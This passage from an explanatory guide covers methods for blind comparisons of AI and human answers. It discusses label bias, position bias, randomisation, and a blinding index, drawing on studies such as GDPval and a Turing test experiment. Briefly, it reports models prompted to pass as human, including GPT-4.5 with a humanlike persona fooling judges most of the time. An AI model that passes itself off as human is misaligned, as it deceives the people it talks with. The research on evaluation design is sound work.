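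This is decent evidence that the AI answers did not win on length and tone alone, but weaker evidence that they won on content, because the gap includes the effects of everything the seven features miss. None of the features directly measures stylistic differences such as smooth transitions or the small slips of someone typing under time pressure. The model also assumes that each extra unit of length shifts the log-odds by the same amount. If judges strongly disliked very short answers and otherwise didn't care about length, the model could underestimate how much style mattered.

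The model also errs in the other direction. A longer answer often has room for an exception that a shorter one leaves out, so part of the model's estimated effect of length is due to legal content. Salinas and colleagues acknowledge that the weights can't be interpreted as causal without strong assumptions.

The test also can't show whether judges recognised the AI answers. If a judge recognised one by its phrasing and marked it up or down for that reason, the regression would not show that effect separately. To find out how style affects judges' choices, researchers have to change the style and see whether the choices change.

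### Removing clues one at a time

The easiest way to prepare the answers is to give instructions before anyone writes them. The AI systems in the law study were instructed to avoid bullet points, filler and restating the question, which removes some of the signs that a chatbot wrote the answer. But a list can be the clearest way to set out the four conditions of a legal rule, and a student using the chatbot normally might well get one. The AI answers in the study may therefore be better or worse than the ones students usually see.

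Matching length removes perhaps the most obvious clue to AI authorship, long-windedness, but it can also make an answer less complete, for example by forcing out a sentence that states an exception. In the law study, the AI systems were told to write 50 to 108 words, ideally about 90. This target was based on sample answers that the professors had submitted with their questions. It matched the average length of those answers, but a quarter of them had 50 words or fewer, so individual pairs could still be very uneven. That may be why length remained the best predictor of the judges' choices. Setting a target for each question, based on the length of its reference answer, would match the pairs more closely.

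Asking for a short answer is safer than shortening a finished one. For a separate test of truthfulness, Nakano and colleagues cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then deleted any unfinished sentence at the end. This left 74 answers, about 3% of the total, empty, and these were counted as truthful.

Editors can also cut stock phrases, such as "Certainly!" at the start and offers of further help at the end, with little loss. Praise is harder to decide on, because a nervous student may benefit from some encouragement. Salinas and colleagues left it in because both the human and AI answers used it. If they had removed it only from the AI answers, "great question" would have become a sign of a human author. Editors should also be careful about cutting phrases of doubt such as "I'm not certain, but", which may look like padding but help the reader judge how far to trust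 what follows.

Removing a model's name from a file name, as the GDPval researchers did, doesn't make the answer harder to judge, but removing citations does. For the Reddit comparison, Nakano and colleagues stripped citations from WebGPT's answers because Reddit answers rarely have any. Raters then had to use a search engine to tell well-sourced claims from invented ones. The edit also didn't fully hide the author, since WebGPT still wrote in a different style from Reddit users. The other comparison handled this better by requiring the contractors to supply references too, so raters could use the citations in both answers to check facts without learning who wrote what.

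Giving the answers a common format means matching their fonts, spacing, quotation marks and headings. Salinas and colleagues lightly standardised these in all answers. In a 90-word paragraph, this removes a clue to who wrote it and almost nothing else. But layout is part of the work in a business report or spreadsheet, and a rater who sees only plain text can't give credit for figures that are easy to find.

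### One voice for every exam problem

The most drastic option is to rewrite both texts in a single style. Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, did this with exam problems in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. They collected about 150 problems from courses at five American universities and had GPT-5 write others. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro tersely summarized the game-theoretic content of every problem, human or AI, then wrote a new word problem from each summary. The original solution still had to work for the new problem.

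The researchers showed the results to 67 students who had taken game theory, more than half of them economics doctoral students. Each student classified 40 problems as human or AI and earned 50 cents for every correct answer. Their average accuracy was 50.9%, about the same as chance. They called 55% of the AI problems human.

Golub and colleagues report that the students as a group could still tell the two kinds apart, because their 2,680 guesses beat chance (p = 0.014). This looks too strong, because the test sets chance at 48.8%. About half of the problems each student saw were human, so guessing should give 50%. The benchmark is probably lower because the pooled set contains more AI problems than human ones, while students leaned towards answering "human". The students' accuracy was 50.9%, which is within one standard error of 50%. When they also saw solutions and were at least moderately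 confident, 53.4% of 920 guesses were correct. That is about two standard errors above 50%, so they may have been slightly able to tell the problems apart.

A simple statistical classifier found a much clearer difference between the human and GPT-5 problems. Using nine countable features, it correctly identified the source of 67% to 70% of the problems it hadn't seen. The most consistent feature was the length of the solution relative to the problem. Human problems needed 2.27 words of solution per word of problem, against 1.66 or 1.96 for GPT-5's, depending on the prompt. Gemini had written all the solutions, so the difference came from the human problems requiring more reasoning relative to their length, not from how people and machines explain their working.

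The rewriting should preserve this clue, because it may well be a real merit of the human problems. But it does remove the author's own wording. That may be acceptable for an exam problem, where the mathematics matters most, although a well-told story can be part of the craft. It would be much worse for a tutoring answer, where the explanation is what the tutor provides. If Gemini reworded both tutors' answers, the comparison would mostly be of which facts each tutor had chosen to include, and the human reference would no longer be human writing.

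No group in the experiment saw the problems in their original words, so we can't tell how much the rewriting concealed. A study of answer quality could include both versions. If the AI share were 60% with the original texts and 52% after rewriting, wording would account for 8 points. That difference could come from clearer sentences or from raters' reactions to a style they recognised, since rewriting would have removed both.

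Asking the AI to pass as human is no substitute for preparing the answers. One of the two prompts in the game theory study did this, and warned GPT-5 that an expert would try to detect AI problems. The resulting problems averaged 188 words, compared with 165 for the plain prompt and 149 for the human problems. This prompt also produced the ratio of 1.66, the furthest from the human figure.

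## What to randomise

Researchers should randomise which raters see labels, which pairs each rater gets, which answer appears on the left and the order of the pairs. Any other rule could correlate with something that also affects which answer raters choose.

If a study fills its blind arm on Monday and its correct-label arm on Thursday, any effect of a chatbot scandal in Wednesday's news would look like an effect of the labels. Randomly assigning raters to arms spreads such differences across the arms, though some imbalance can remain by chance. Haverals and Martin checked for such imbalance in their Queneau experiment and found no significant differences in background between the raters in the three arms.

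The choice of pairs matters because the AI share depends heavily on who wrote the reference answer. In the contract law study, an arm that got more of the weakest professor's answers would have shown a higher AI share regardless of its labels. Letting raters pick their own questions is also risky, since people who know a subject well may judge its answers differently.

A fixed order of pairs distorts the label gap less, as long as every arm uses the same order. But raters then always judge the same pair last, when they are tired and may also have learned what the AI answers sound like.

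### A balanced assignment

Tossing a coin for every decision works well enough in a very large study. In a smaller one the counts come out uneven, and a pair may get twelve blind raters and four who see labels. The following scheme avoids this, assuming 30 pairs, three arms and five pairs per rater.

1. Shuffle the 30 pairs and deal them into six sets of five.
2. In each set, pick two pairs at random and put the AI answer on the left. In the other three, put it on the right. Then make a mirror version of the set with every side reversed.
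3. Write a ticket for each combination of set, version and arm. Six sets, two versions and three arms make 36 tickets.
4. Shuffle the tickets and give one to each of the next 36 raters.
5. Shuffle the order of the five pairs separately for each rater.
6. Return to step 1 for the next 36 raters.

After 36 raters, each pair has six judgments, one in each arm with the AI answer on the left and one in each arm with it on the right. After 360 raters, each pair has 20 judgments per arm, ten with the AI answer on each side.

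If a rater drops out, the next new rater can take over their assignment. That keeps the counts even, but if raters who dislike AI quit because of the labels, those who remain in the labelled arms will differ from those in the blind arm. A study should therefore report how many raters each arm lost.

Haverals and Martin used a similar plan, but without the mirrored sides. Each arm had six groups of 30 to 33 raters, and each group judged five of the 30 styles. The software randomised the sides and the order for each rater.

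### The advantage of coming first

Suppose raters choose the first of two equally good answers 55% of the time. If the AI answer always comes first, raters will prefer it to an equally good reference answer 55% of the time, giving it a preference margin of +10. More raters would only make this false lead look more certain.

If a coin decides which answer comes first, the AI answer gets 55% when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, which averages out at 50%. The coin still adds a little noise, because the AI answer might come first in 58 of 100 choices, which would raise its expected share by 0.8 of a percentage point. Ordinary sampling error is much larger, but mirrored sides remove this noise with no drawback.

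Showing each pair in both orders, to different raters if necessary, also lets researchers measure the bias. Say that the AI share is 60% when the AI answer comes first and 50% when it comes second. The arithmetic is the same as for swapped labels: the mean, 55%, estimates the content preference, and half the difference, 5 points, estimates the effect of position. On the log-odds scale,

log-odds of choosing the AI answer = content preference + *b* if it comes first

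log-odds of choosing the AI answer = content preference − *b* if it comes second

where the content preference is also in log-odds. A 55% first-choice rate at equal quality corresponds to a *b* of about 0.20. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on AI judges, uses a model of this kind and credits it to Davidson and Beaver, who published it in 1977.

Unless each pair is shown in both orders, a bias towards one position is hard to identify, even in a large dataset. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected human choices between two answers for training AI models. The second answer won in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, with no overall winner in the rest. The later answer may have made a stronger impression, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers, but the researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right. *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well AI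 models understand persuasion, has a similar problem with its human data, because the correct answer came second in most of the items that people saw.

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on human raters. It compared 30 language models in ten Indian languages, put each model's answers in the two positions equally often, and repeated 10% of the pairs with the sides flipped. The human verdict stayed the same over 90% of the time on average, and some of the changes were probably due to inconsistency rather than position bias. The first answer's average lead over the second was therefore at most about 10 points, the size in the example above. This limit may be higher where the two answers are closer in quality than these were.

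Balanced sides have one side effect. A rater who chooses by position isn't responding to quality, so averaging over both orders pulls the AI share towards 50%. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, work out how much. Let *D* be the first answer's lead over the second at equal quality, as a fraction. Near a 50% share, balancing shrinks the measured preference, in log-odds, by a factor of about

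1 − *D*²

If raters choose the first answer 55% of the time, *D* is 0.10 and the loss is 1%, which is negligible. If they choose it 90% of the time, *D* is 0.8, and a true AI share of 60% would be measured as about 54%. Human raters are very unlikely to favour the first answer that strongly, but some AI judges do. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), position decided a median of 40% of the items.

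Researchers who forget to randomise can sometimes still use their data. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate five AI answers to each of thousands of work tasks, but randomised the order of the answers for only some of the raters. They compared the results with and without random order and found no meaningful difference, a check they could run only because part of the data was randomised.

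### Separate groups or the same people

The three-arm design gives each arm its own raters. The alternative is a within-person design, in which every rater judges some pairs blind, some with correct labels and some with swapped labels.

A study needs fewer raters if each one judges answers under every label. A rater who dislikes polished prose dislikes it whatever the label, so the dislike cancels out when researchers subtract that person's choices in one condition from those in another. Mitrevska and colleagues ran their face experiment this way, with only 30 people.

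Raters notice when only some pairs are labelled. Someone who has judged three pairs without labels and then sees "human" and "AI" above the fourth can work out that the study is about labels and answer accordingly. Their later judgements of unlabelled pairs are no longer blind either, since they now suspect that one of the two answers came from an AI. Putting all the unlabelled pairs first avoids that, but raters are then more tired when they judge the labelled ones.

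Mitrevska and colleagues point out that when the label is visible, the wish to please a researcher can influence what people report. They recorded brain activity and eye movements, which are harder to adjust for that purpose. A study of answer quality can't use these measures instead, because it needs to measure people's choices.

Mixing only correct and swapped labels is less risky, because every pair then carries one "human" and one "AI" label and looks the same whether the labels are true or false. Researchers could give each rater correct labels on some pairs and swapped labels on others, then calculate the label gap within each rater. This fails if the texts reveal whether a human or an AI wrote them, since a rater who sees obvious chatbot prose labelled "human" may stop believing all the other labels.

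Haverals and Martin kept their human groups separate so that raters wouldn't detect the manipulation. In a second study they put AI raters through all three arms. This is safer with a model than with people, because the earlier labels can't affect its judgment if each pair is sent in a fresh request. People can remember earlier labels, so a label effect measured within the same people may not be comparable with one measured between separate groups.

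### The Replicant Effect

A rater can start thinking about AI without seeing a label. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019) reports three online experiments that tested this by measuring trust in Airbnb hosts. Humans had written all the profiles, and participants rated their trust in each host from 0 to 100.

In one experiment, all participants rated the same ten profiles. Half believed that the hosts had written them all. The others watched a short video of an invented AI system and believed that the system had written them all. Average trust was 66.64 in both groups.

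The researchers then told new participants that AI had written some of the ten profiles and hosts the others, without saying which. This time, the more people suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted the host. For profiles that had earned high trust in earlier research, each step towards "definitely AI-generated" on a six-point scale was associated with about 2.5 points less trust. This is only a correlation, and people may suspect AI because they already find a profile untrustworthy.

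The last experiment addresses this problem. Jakesch and colleagues selected 15 profiles that pretest participants had found AI-like and 15 they had found human-like, and randomly assigned new participants to four groups. The averages below are derived from the paper's regression.

| What participants were told | AI-like profiles | Human-like profiles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote all of them | 71.1 | 69.3 | +1.8 |
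| Mixed set, no labels | 70.3 | 71.5 | −1.3 |
| Mixed set, with labels | 68.7 | 71.3 | −2.5 |
| Mixed set, participants judge the source before rating trust | 66.2 | 69.4 | −3.2 |

When people were told only that the set was mixed, the difference in ratings shifted by about 3 points against the AI-like profiles. Without labels, most of this shift came from higher ratings for the human-like profiles, and neither group's change is reliable by itself. The paper describes the shift as distrust of AI, but it is safer to say that ratings of the two kinds of profile moved apart once people had a reason to sort them.

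The researchers call this the Replicant Effect. Their evidence that it appears only in mixed sets is somewhat weak. Participants varied so much that the experiment with uniform sets could have missed a penalty of about 2 points, and labelling the AI-like profiles in a mixed set lowered their ratings by only 2.4 points.

Whether or not that claim holds, a blind arm whose instructions mention that AI wrote some of the answers is the "mixed set, no labels" group. Its raters will try to spot the AI answers, and the AI share will include any penalty or bonus they give answers they suspect are AI-written. Raters in the blind arm should therefore see no mention of AI before their last choice, whether in the study's title, the instructions or the background questions. Haverals and Martin asked only the labelled arms how often they used AI tools. The bottom row of the table is also a good reason to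 ask raters to guess the sources only after they have made all their choices.

Not mentioning AI won't stop all raters from suspecting it. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, studied 863 critical Amazon reviews of bestselling books. Reviewers suspected AI authorship in 35.1% of the reviews of books about generative AI, and in less than 6% of the reviews in every other category. The high figure is based on only 37 reviews, and those books may well contain more AI text. Still, a study with a blind arm might do well to avoid asking raters about AI, since the questions could make them suspect it.

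### Keeping staff and analysts blind

Raters can also infer an answer's source from how staff behave. A staff member who knows that the next group will see swapped labels may stress the labels too much, or hesitate when asked whether they are accurate. The simplest remedy is to put all instructions on the screen. Anyone who has to brief raters in person shouldn't know their arm or which answer came from the AI. A computer should also generate the list of random assignments before recruitment starts, so that staff can't steer a keen volunteer into a particular arm.

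The danger is greater after the data are collected, because researchers often exclude a lot of them. Jakesch and colleagues dropped between 26% and 36% of participants in each experiment. Mertens and colleagues excluded about 43% of their initial data and collected replacements, for reasons such as repetitive ratings or implausibly short reading times. Exclusion rules like these are often sensible, but they leave room for judgement.

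Excluding a few raters by judgement can change the result. Suppose 200 blind raters make five choices each and choose the AI answer 500 times out of 1,000. An analyst decides that ten raters who never chose it were careless, and removes their 50 choices. The AI share rises from 50% to 52.6%. If the analyst had instead removed ten raters who always chose the AI answer, the share would have fallen to 47.4%.

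Analysts should fix the exclusion rules in advance and apply them to a file in which code letters replace the names of the arms and author types. The rules should rely on criteria such as failed attention checks, not on participants' choices. Jakesch and colleagues did exclude some people based on their responses, removing those whose average trust rating was unusually high or low. But they kept four participants who failed a late check on whether they remembered the AI system, citing the risks of excluding people after random assignment.

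Anyone who interprets written comments also needs to be blinded. Haverals and Martin had coders classify the reasons that AI raters gave for their choices, and the coders did not see who had written the texts or how they were labelled.

### Five choices are not five raters

Even with random assignment, five choices by one rater are weaker evidence about people in general than one choice each from five raters. A rater who dislikes tidy, confident prose, for example, may reject the AI answer in all five pairs.

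Choices on the same question are also correlated. If the AI happens to write a poor answer to one question, 30 raters may all reject it. Their choices are strong evidence that this answer is poor, but they test the AI on only one question.

Haverals and Martin's interval for the blind arm is what 930 independent choices would give. But the choices came from 186 raters and 30 pairs, so the interval is probably too narrow for generalising to other readers and texts. Differences between pairs affect the label gap less, because every arm judged the same 30 pairs and a poor AI text lowers the share of choices for AI in every arm. Differences between raters don't cancel this way, because each arm has different people.

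The standard errors in Jakesch and colleagues' last experiment changed considerably when they stopped treating the 2,080 ratings as independent and allowed each of the 208 participants a personal level of trust. For human-like profiles, the standard error of the difference between the unlabelled mixed group and the control group rose from 1.4 to 2.4 points. For the 3-point difference between AI-like and human-like profiles, it fell from 2.0 to 1.4, and the difference became statistically significant. Each participant had rated both kinds of profile, so a generally trusting person raised both averages without changing the difference between them.

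The label gap in a three-arm study is a comparison between groups, so treating each rater's choices as independent will usually make it look more certain than it is. Mertens and colleagues clustered their standard errors by participant, which treats one person's ratings as related. Liu and colleagues clustered theirs by question. A study with few questions and several choices per rater needs to allow for clustering by both rater and question.

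## Checking whether raters could tell which answer was AI

Random assignment and balanced sides don't stop raters from recognising an unlabelled AI answer by its prose, so researchers have to check whether raters in the blind arm could tell which answer was AI.

### What GDPval's graders could see

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, is a useful case because its makers were so careful with the rest of its design. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based 1,320 tasks on their own work. Patwardhan and colleagues used 220 of them for the published comparisons, five for each of 44 occupations. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write up the club's booking procedure. Each reference answer is a professional's own version of the work, which took nearly seven hours on average.

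Each model did every task three times, and three experts from the same occupation graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The graders saw the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. They ranked the pieces of work and explained the ranking in writing.

The 71% agreement between graders counts cases where one grader picked a winner and the other called a tie as half an agreement. Two graders choosing by coin toss would agree 50% of the time, so 71% is slightly closer to chance than to full agreement. This level of disagreement also limits how large a preference margin can get. When other experts re-rated comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred the model's work in 23% of their ratings.

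Patwardhan and colleagues did not edit the style or content of the models' answers because they wanted to grade what the models had really produced. They concede in a footnote that phrasing may have shown raters which answers were AI-written.

Faulty or missing files could also reveal which answers were AI. Over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, and Gemini and Grok often promised a file but didn't supply it. An expert who saw a few of these could learn to recognize AI work. The paper's timing figures use only each expert's first attempt at a question, which suggests that some experts graded the same task more than once. They would presumably have seen the same human file each time but different AI files, and editing the files wouldn't remove that clue.

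None of this shows that graders guessed correctly. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman found that people take first-person pronouns as a sign of a human author. If GDPval's graders did the same, Claude's habit of writing in the first person would have made its work seem more human. Patwardhan and colleagues don't report the graders' guesses, so we can't tell from the footnote how many recognised the AI work and how many mistook it for the human's. Counting the graders whose written explanations mention AI would at least give a minimum for how many had a suspicion.

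In September 2025, the leading model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied against the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. The top model reached roughly 74% in Patwardhan and colleagues' updated results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84.9% for GPT‑5.5, released in April, which means the professional's work beat GPT‑5.5's about 15% of the time.

OpenAI's later launch pages drop the comparison with people. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead reports a score from GDPval-AA, a version run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, and the result tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, leave GDPval out. GDPval-AA uses blind pairwise comparisons to give each model an Elo rating, a score from chess in which the gap between two players implies how often the stronger one wins. According to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*,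 Claude Opus 5.5 led in late November 2026 with 1,866 points, on a scale that fixes one DeepSeek model at 1,600. By the usual Elo formula, it would beat that DeepSeek model about 82% of the time, but the rating doesn't measure how it would do against a professional. OpenAI still uses the original tasks in *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), which compares gains on GDPval with growth in business use.

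### The source guess and the blinding index

Raters guess the source by answering one question, "Which of these two answers do you think an AI wrote?" They can pick left, right or "cannot tell". This comes among the closing questions, after every choice between answers.

Suppose 100 raters answer, and 55 guess right, 25 guess wrong and 20 cannot tell. The blinding index is

(right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers = (55 − 25) / 100 = 0.30

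At 0, right and wrong guesses balance. The index can also be negative, down to −1 if everyone guessed wrong.

Accuracy is more familiar than the index, but it depends on how a study treats raters who don't know. In the example, 55% of all raters guessed right, or 69% of those who made a guess. Without the "cannot tell" option, the 20 unsure raters would have to guess, and about ten would be right by luck, so accuracy would be 65%. Accuracy differs across these three calculations even though the raters know the same amount in each. The index is 0.30 with the "cannot tell" option and (65 − 35) / 100 = 0.30 without it.

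An index based on one hundred guesses is only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.47. The overall index can also be 0 even though most raters had a definite view about every pair. This happens if the index is 0.60 on half the pairs and −0.60 on the other half. Researchers should therefore also calculate the index for each pair and report how many raters chose "cannot tell".

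The index comes from medicine. A patient in a drug trial who works out that the pill is real may feel better for that reason alone, so researchers ask patients what they think they are taking. In *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials* (2004), Bang, Ni and Davis proposed subtracting wrong guesses from right ones, separately for the drug and placebo groups.

The index is calculated separately for each group because hopeful patients tend to believe they got the drug. If 60 of the 100 patients in each group answer "drug", 20 answer "placebo" and 20 don't know, the index is 0.40 in the drug group and −0.40 in the placebo group. The two groups answered alike, so their guesses don't show who got what, but someone who saw only the drug group's index would think the blinding had failed. In a pairwise comparison, one guess assigns an author to both answers, so a single index is enough.

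### Guessing worse than chance

A negative index in a pairwise comparison means that raters took the AI answer for the human one more often than not. Raters with nothing to go on would score near 0, so a reliably negative index means that the raters noticed a difference between the texts and drew the wrong conclusion from it, not that blinding worked especially well.

In the best-known study, *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (Porter and Machery, 2024), 1,634 people each judged ten poems. Five were by a well-known poet, such as Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson or Sylvia Plath, and the now outdated ChatGPT 3.5 had written the other five in that poet's style. People identified the author type correctly 46.6% of the time, an index of −0.07. A general reluctance to answer "AI" can't explain this, because someone who called all ten poems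 human would have scored exactly 50%. The five poems that people least often called human were all by human poets. So, despite the title, people could distinguish the two kinds of poem slightly, but they tended to mistake each kind for the other.

Porter and Machery suggest that readers liked the AI poems because they were easier to follow, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for AI incoherence. The 46.6% accuracy can't be used to predict how people read prose answers from current models. But if readers generally tend to attribute whatever they enjoyed to a human, source guesses are harder to interpret.

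### Who can spot AI text

More recent evidence points in both directions, depending on who is reading and what.

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people to label 300 non-fiction articles as human or AI-written. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about one article, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or otherwise altered to disguise them. These readers, who had no special training, noticed words common in AI writing, as well as its formality and lack of originality. Readers who rarely used such tools did little better than chance.

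This figure is very high, even allowing that a vote of five is more reliable than one rater and that a whole article contains more clues than a 90-word answer. It is a problem for studies that recruit expert raters, since an accountant or lawyer today may well use a chatbot every day. We can infer little about such people from crowd workers who couldn't recognise AI text in 2023.

Familiarity doesn't always help raters recognise AI text. Golub and colleagues (2026) paid game theory students for each correct guess, after an AI model had reworded every exam problem in one style. The students were right 50.9% of the time, an index of 0.02. In the 2025 study of software requirements, people who knew AI tools well were not significantly better at guessing than the rest. A list of requirements follows a template, so it may have little personal style to recognise.

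Instructions to the model can change the result even more than the choice of reader. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had judges hold two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with an AI model, and then say which was the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions told it to adopt a humanlike persona, an index of −0.46. They picked the same model 36% of the time without the persona, an index of 0.28. Live conversation is a different task from reading an answer, but the result shows why neither "people can't detect AI" nor its opposite should be quoted as a general fact, and why each study has to ask its own raters which of its answers they think AI wrote.

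### What a failure of blinding costs

The blinding index can also help to estimate how far a leak distorts the result. Take the content preference *q* and the label effect *b* from the three-arm design. Suppose that a rater who guesses the source reacts exactly as if a label had supplied it. Right guesses then lower the AI share by *b*, wrong guesses raise it by *b*, and unsure raters leave it at *q*. If a fraction *r* of raters guess right and a fraction *w* guess wrong,

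blind AI share = *q* − *r* × *b* + *w* × *b* = *q* − (blinding index) × *b*

With an index of 0.30 and the 6.9 points from the Queneau experiment, the blind arm would understate the AI share by about 2 points. The real understatement is probably smaller, because most people trust a hunch less than a label. With a negative index, the blind arm would overstate the AI share, because raters would more often mistake the AI answer for the human one and favor it for that reason.

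In the worst case, graders recognise every AI answer. If GDPval's graders had done so in 2025 and had disliked AI as much as the Queneau raters did, a score of 47.6% would correspond to about 54.5% from blind graders, with the shift calculated on the log-odds scale. (Scores that include ties aren't exactly the share of choices that went to AI, but the shift would be similar in size.) The main reported finding at the time was that models were approaching parity with experts, and a shift of this size would put the best model above parity instead of below it. The shift matters much less for GPT-5.5, whose score would move from 84.9% to about 88%, or to 81% if graders favoured AI work when they recognised it.

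The contract law result also holds. Nobody asked the professors to guess which answers were AI, so the worst case is that they recognised every one. Even then, with a bias as large as the one in the Queneau study, the AI share on content alone would be about 80% if they disliked AI and 70% if they liked it, compared with the measured 75%.

### Guessing first and choosing second

The largest three-arm study described here is *Human Bias in the Face of AI*. In its three tasks, AI models rewrote introductions to Wikipedia articles to make them more readable, summarised news articles and argued for a position such as "Social media should verify user identities". For each task, the researchers paired each of 200 human texts with one text from each of three models (GPT-4o, Claude 2 and the small Llama 3.1 8B), which gave 600 pairs. Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small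 online jobs, judged each pair in each arm, making 16,200 judgements across the three tasks.

The paper reports the shares for the human texts, which are converted to AI shares below. The blinding index is calculated from the guesses in the blind arm.

| Task | Blind | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Label gap | Blinding index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 points | 0.00 |
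| Summarising | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 points | 0.14 |
| Persuading | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 points | 0.00 |

Half the label gap is 16 to 19 points, more than twice the figure for the Queneau raters. The abstract describes the preference for texts labelled as human as "over 30%", but this is a relative change. In the rephrasing task, correct labels raised the human texts' share from 48.8% to 64.8%, an increase of 16 percentage points, or about a third of 48.8. For persuasion, the paper gives a relative rise of 26.1%, but the shares in its results table, 48.9% and 63.7%, imply 30.3%.

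The researchers conclude that workers couldn't tell AI text from human text. This is right for rephrasing and persuasion, where 49.93% and 50.06% of guesses were wrong. For the summaries, only 43.1% were wrong. With 1,800 guesses per task, that is nearly six standard errors from an even split, so workers clearly could tell some of the time. Length may have helped them, since the AI summaries averaged 44 words and the human ones 36.

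The summaries also allow a rough test of the formula for leaks. Averaging the two labelled arms gives a *q* of 57.9%, and *b* is about 18.7 points. An index of 0.14 should lower the AI summaries' share in the blind arm by about 2.6 points, to 55.3%. The measured share was 55.0%. For the other two tasks, the formula predicts almost no drop, and the blind shares are 0.6 and 1.3 points below the mean of the labelled arms. The sampling error on each of these differences is nearly three points either way, so the close match could be luck.

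The study's blind arm has a serious flaw. Workers had to say which text a human had more likely written before they said which one they preferred. They therefore learned that one text came from an AI and, in effect, labeled the texts themselves before judging them. Someone who has just picked text 2 as the human one may well then prefer it, whether out of bias or just to be consistent. In the last Airbnb experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, the ratings of AI-like and human-like profiles also differed most among participants who judged the source first.

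This problem doesn't affect the label gap, because workers in the labelled arms didn't have to guess. But it means the blind arm isn't a clean baseline. Where the index is 0, workers guessed equally often that each text was the AI's, so their guesses probably didn't distort the average much. It would have been easy to ask the two questions in the other order.

Some workers also seem not to have read closely. The models had instructions to make the Wikipedia texts more readable, and workers judged which text was more readable, yet the AI share was only 51%. Blind workers chose Llama's rephrasings 52.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 53.0%, although GPT-4o was a far stronger model. The researchers replaced only answers that took less than 20 seconds, even in the task that included a full news article. Reading a label takes a second, so careless workers could rely on it and make *b* look larger than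 it would be among people who read the texts. However, the median times of three to four minutes per judgement suggest that most workers did some reading.

### Why splitting the results by guess misleads

An obvious way to use raters' guesses about which answer was AI is to compare those who guessed right with those who guessed wrong. If those who guessed right choose the AI answer less often, recognising the AI seems to put people off. Another common idea is to drop everyone who guessed right and keep only the others, who are presumed blind.

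Both analyses fail if people call a text human because they like it. Suppose 1,000 blind raters have no bias against AI and no ability to recognise it. The two answers are equally good, so 500 raters prefer each. When asked afterwards which answer was human, 70% guess that it was the one they preferred.

| | Preferred the AI answer | Preferred the reference answer | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed right | 150 | 350 | 30% |
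| Guessed wrong | 350 | 150 | 70% |

In this example, the raters didn't care who wrote the answers, and their preferences caused their guesses. The true AI share is 50%. But an analyst who compares the rows will report that recognising the AI cuts its share by 40 points, and one who drops the raters who guessed right will report that properly blinded raters favour the AI by 70 to 30.

*Human Bias in the Face of AI* contains a version of this analysis. The researchers sorted the blind judgements into four groups, by which text the worker took for AI and which one the worker preferred. A chi-squared test, which measures how far counts depart from what chance would give, produced a value of 28.4 (p < 0.00001), and they concluded that workers were biased even without labels. But the counts would also be uneven if workers had first decided which text they liked and then guessed that it was the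 human one. The value alone doesn't show whether workers preferred the text they took for human, and a habit of choosing whichever text came first could have increased it.

Raters' preferences can also distort the overall index. Suppose the AI answer is much better and 75% of raters prefer it. If raters again can't recognise AI text, and 70% of them credit a human with the answer they preferred, 40% will guess right and 60% wrong. The index is −0.20, although no guess affected any choice. If other raters do recognise the AI answer by its style, their right guesses can bring the index back up to 0. So when the AI answer wins easily, an index near 0 is weaker evidence of blindness than it seems. Asking raters for the reason behind their guess can help separate the two effects. "It used a lot of dashes" suggests the rater recognised the style, while "it was the better answer" suggests the guess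 followed from the preference.

Using a separate group of raters for the guesses keeps the question from influencing anyone's choice, but liking an answer can still affect the guesses, because both groups read the same good and bad texts. Researchers can't randomise guesses, but they can randomise a clue. They could leave the em dashes in a random half of the AI answers and replace them with commas in the other half. If the index is 0.40 with dashes and 0.10 without, the dashes helped raters identify the AI answers. If the AI share is also lower with dashes, the dashes reduced votes for the AI answers, either because raters recognised a machine or because they dislike dashes.

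## What raters are told before and after

Raters learn something from every question researchers ask them. Asking which answer an AI wrote, for example, reveals that an AI wrote one of them. Researchers therefore need to plan the opening instructions and closing questions as carefully as the comparisons. They must also use the closing screens to tell raters about any false labels.

### The opening instructions

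Raters in a blind arm need to know that they will read pairs of answers to the same question, what counts as the better answer, how long the study takes, what it pays and that they can stop. They don't need to know that an AI wrote half of the answers. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, told participants that they were joining a public opinion survey. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, advertised a survey about the quality and impression of written messages. Both descriptions are incomplete but roughly true. A lie such as "Human tutors wrote all the answers" is unnecessary, because an incomplete description keeps AI out of raters' minds just as well.

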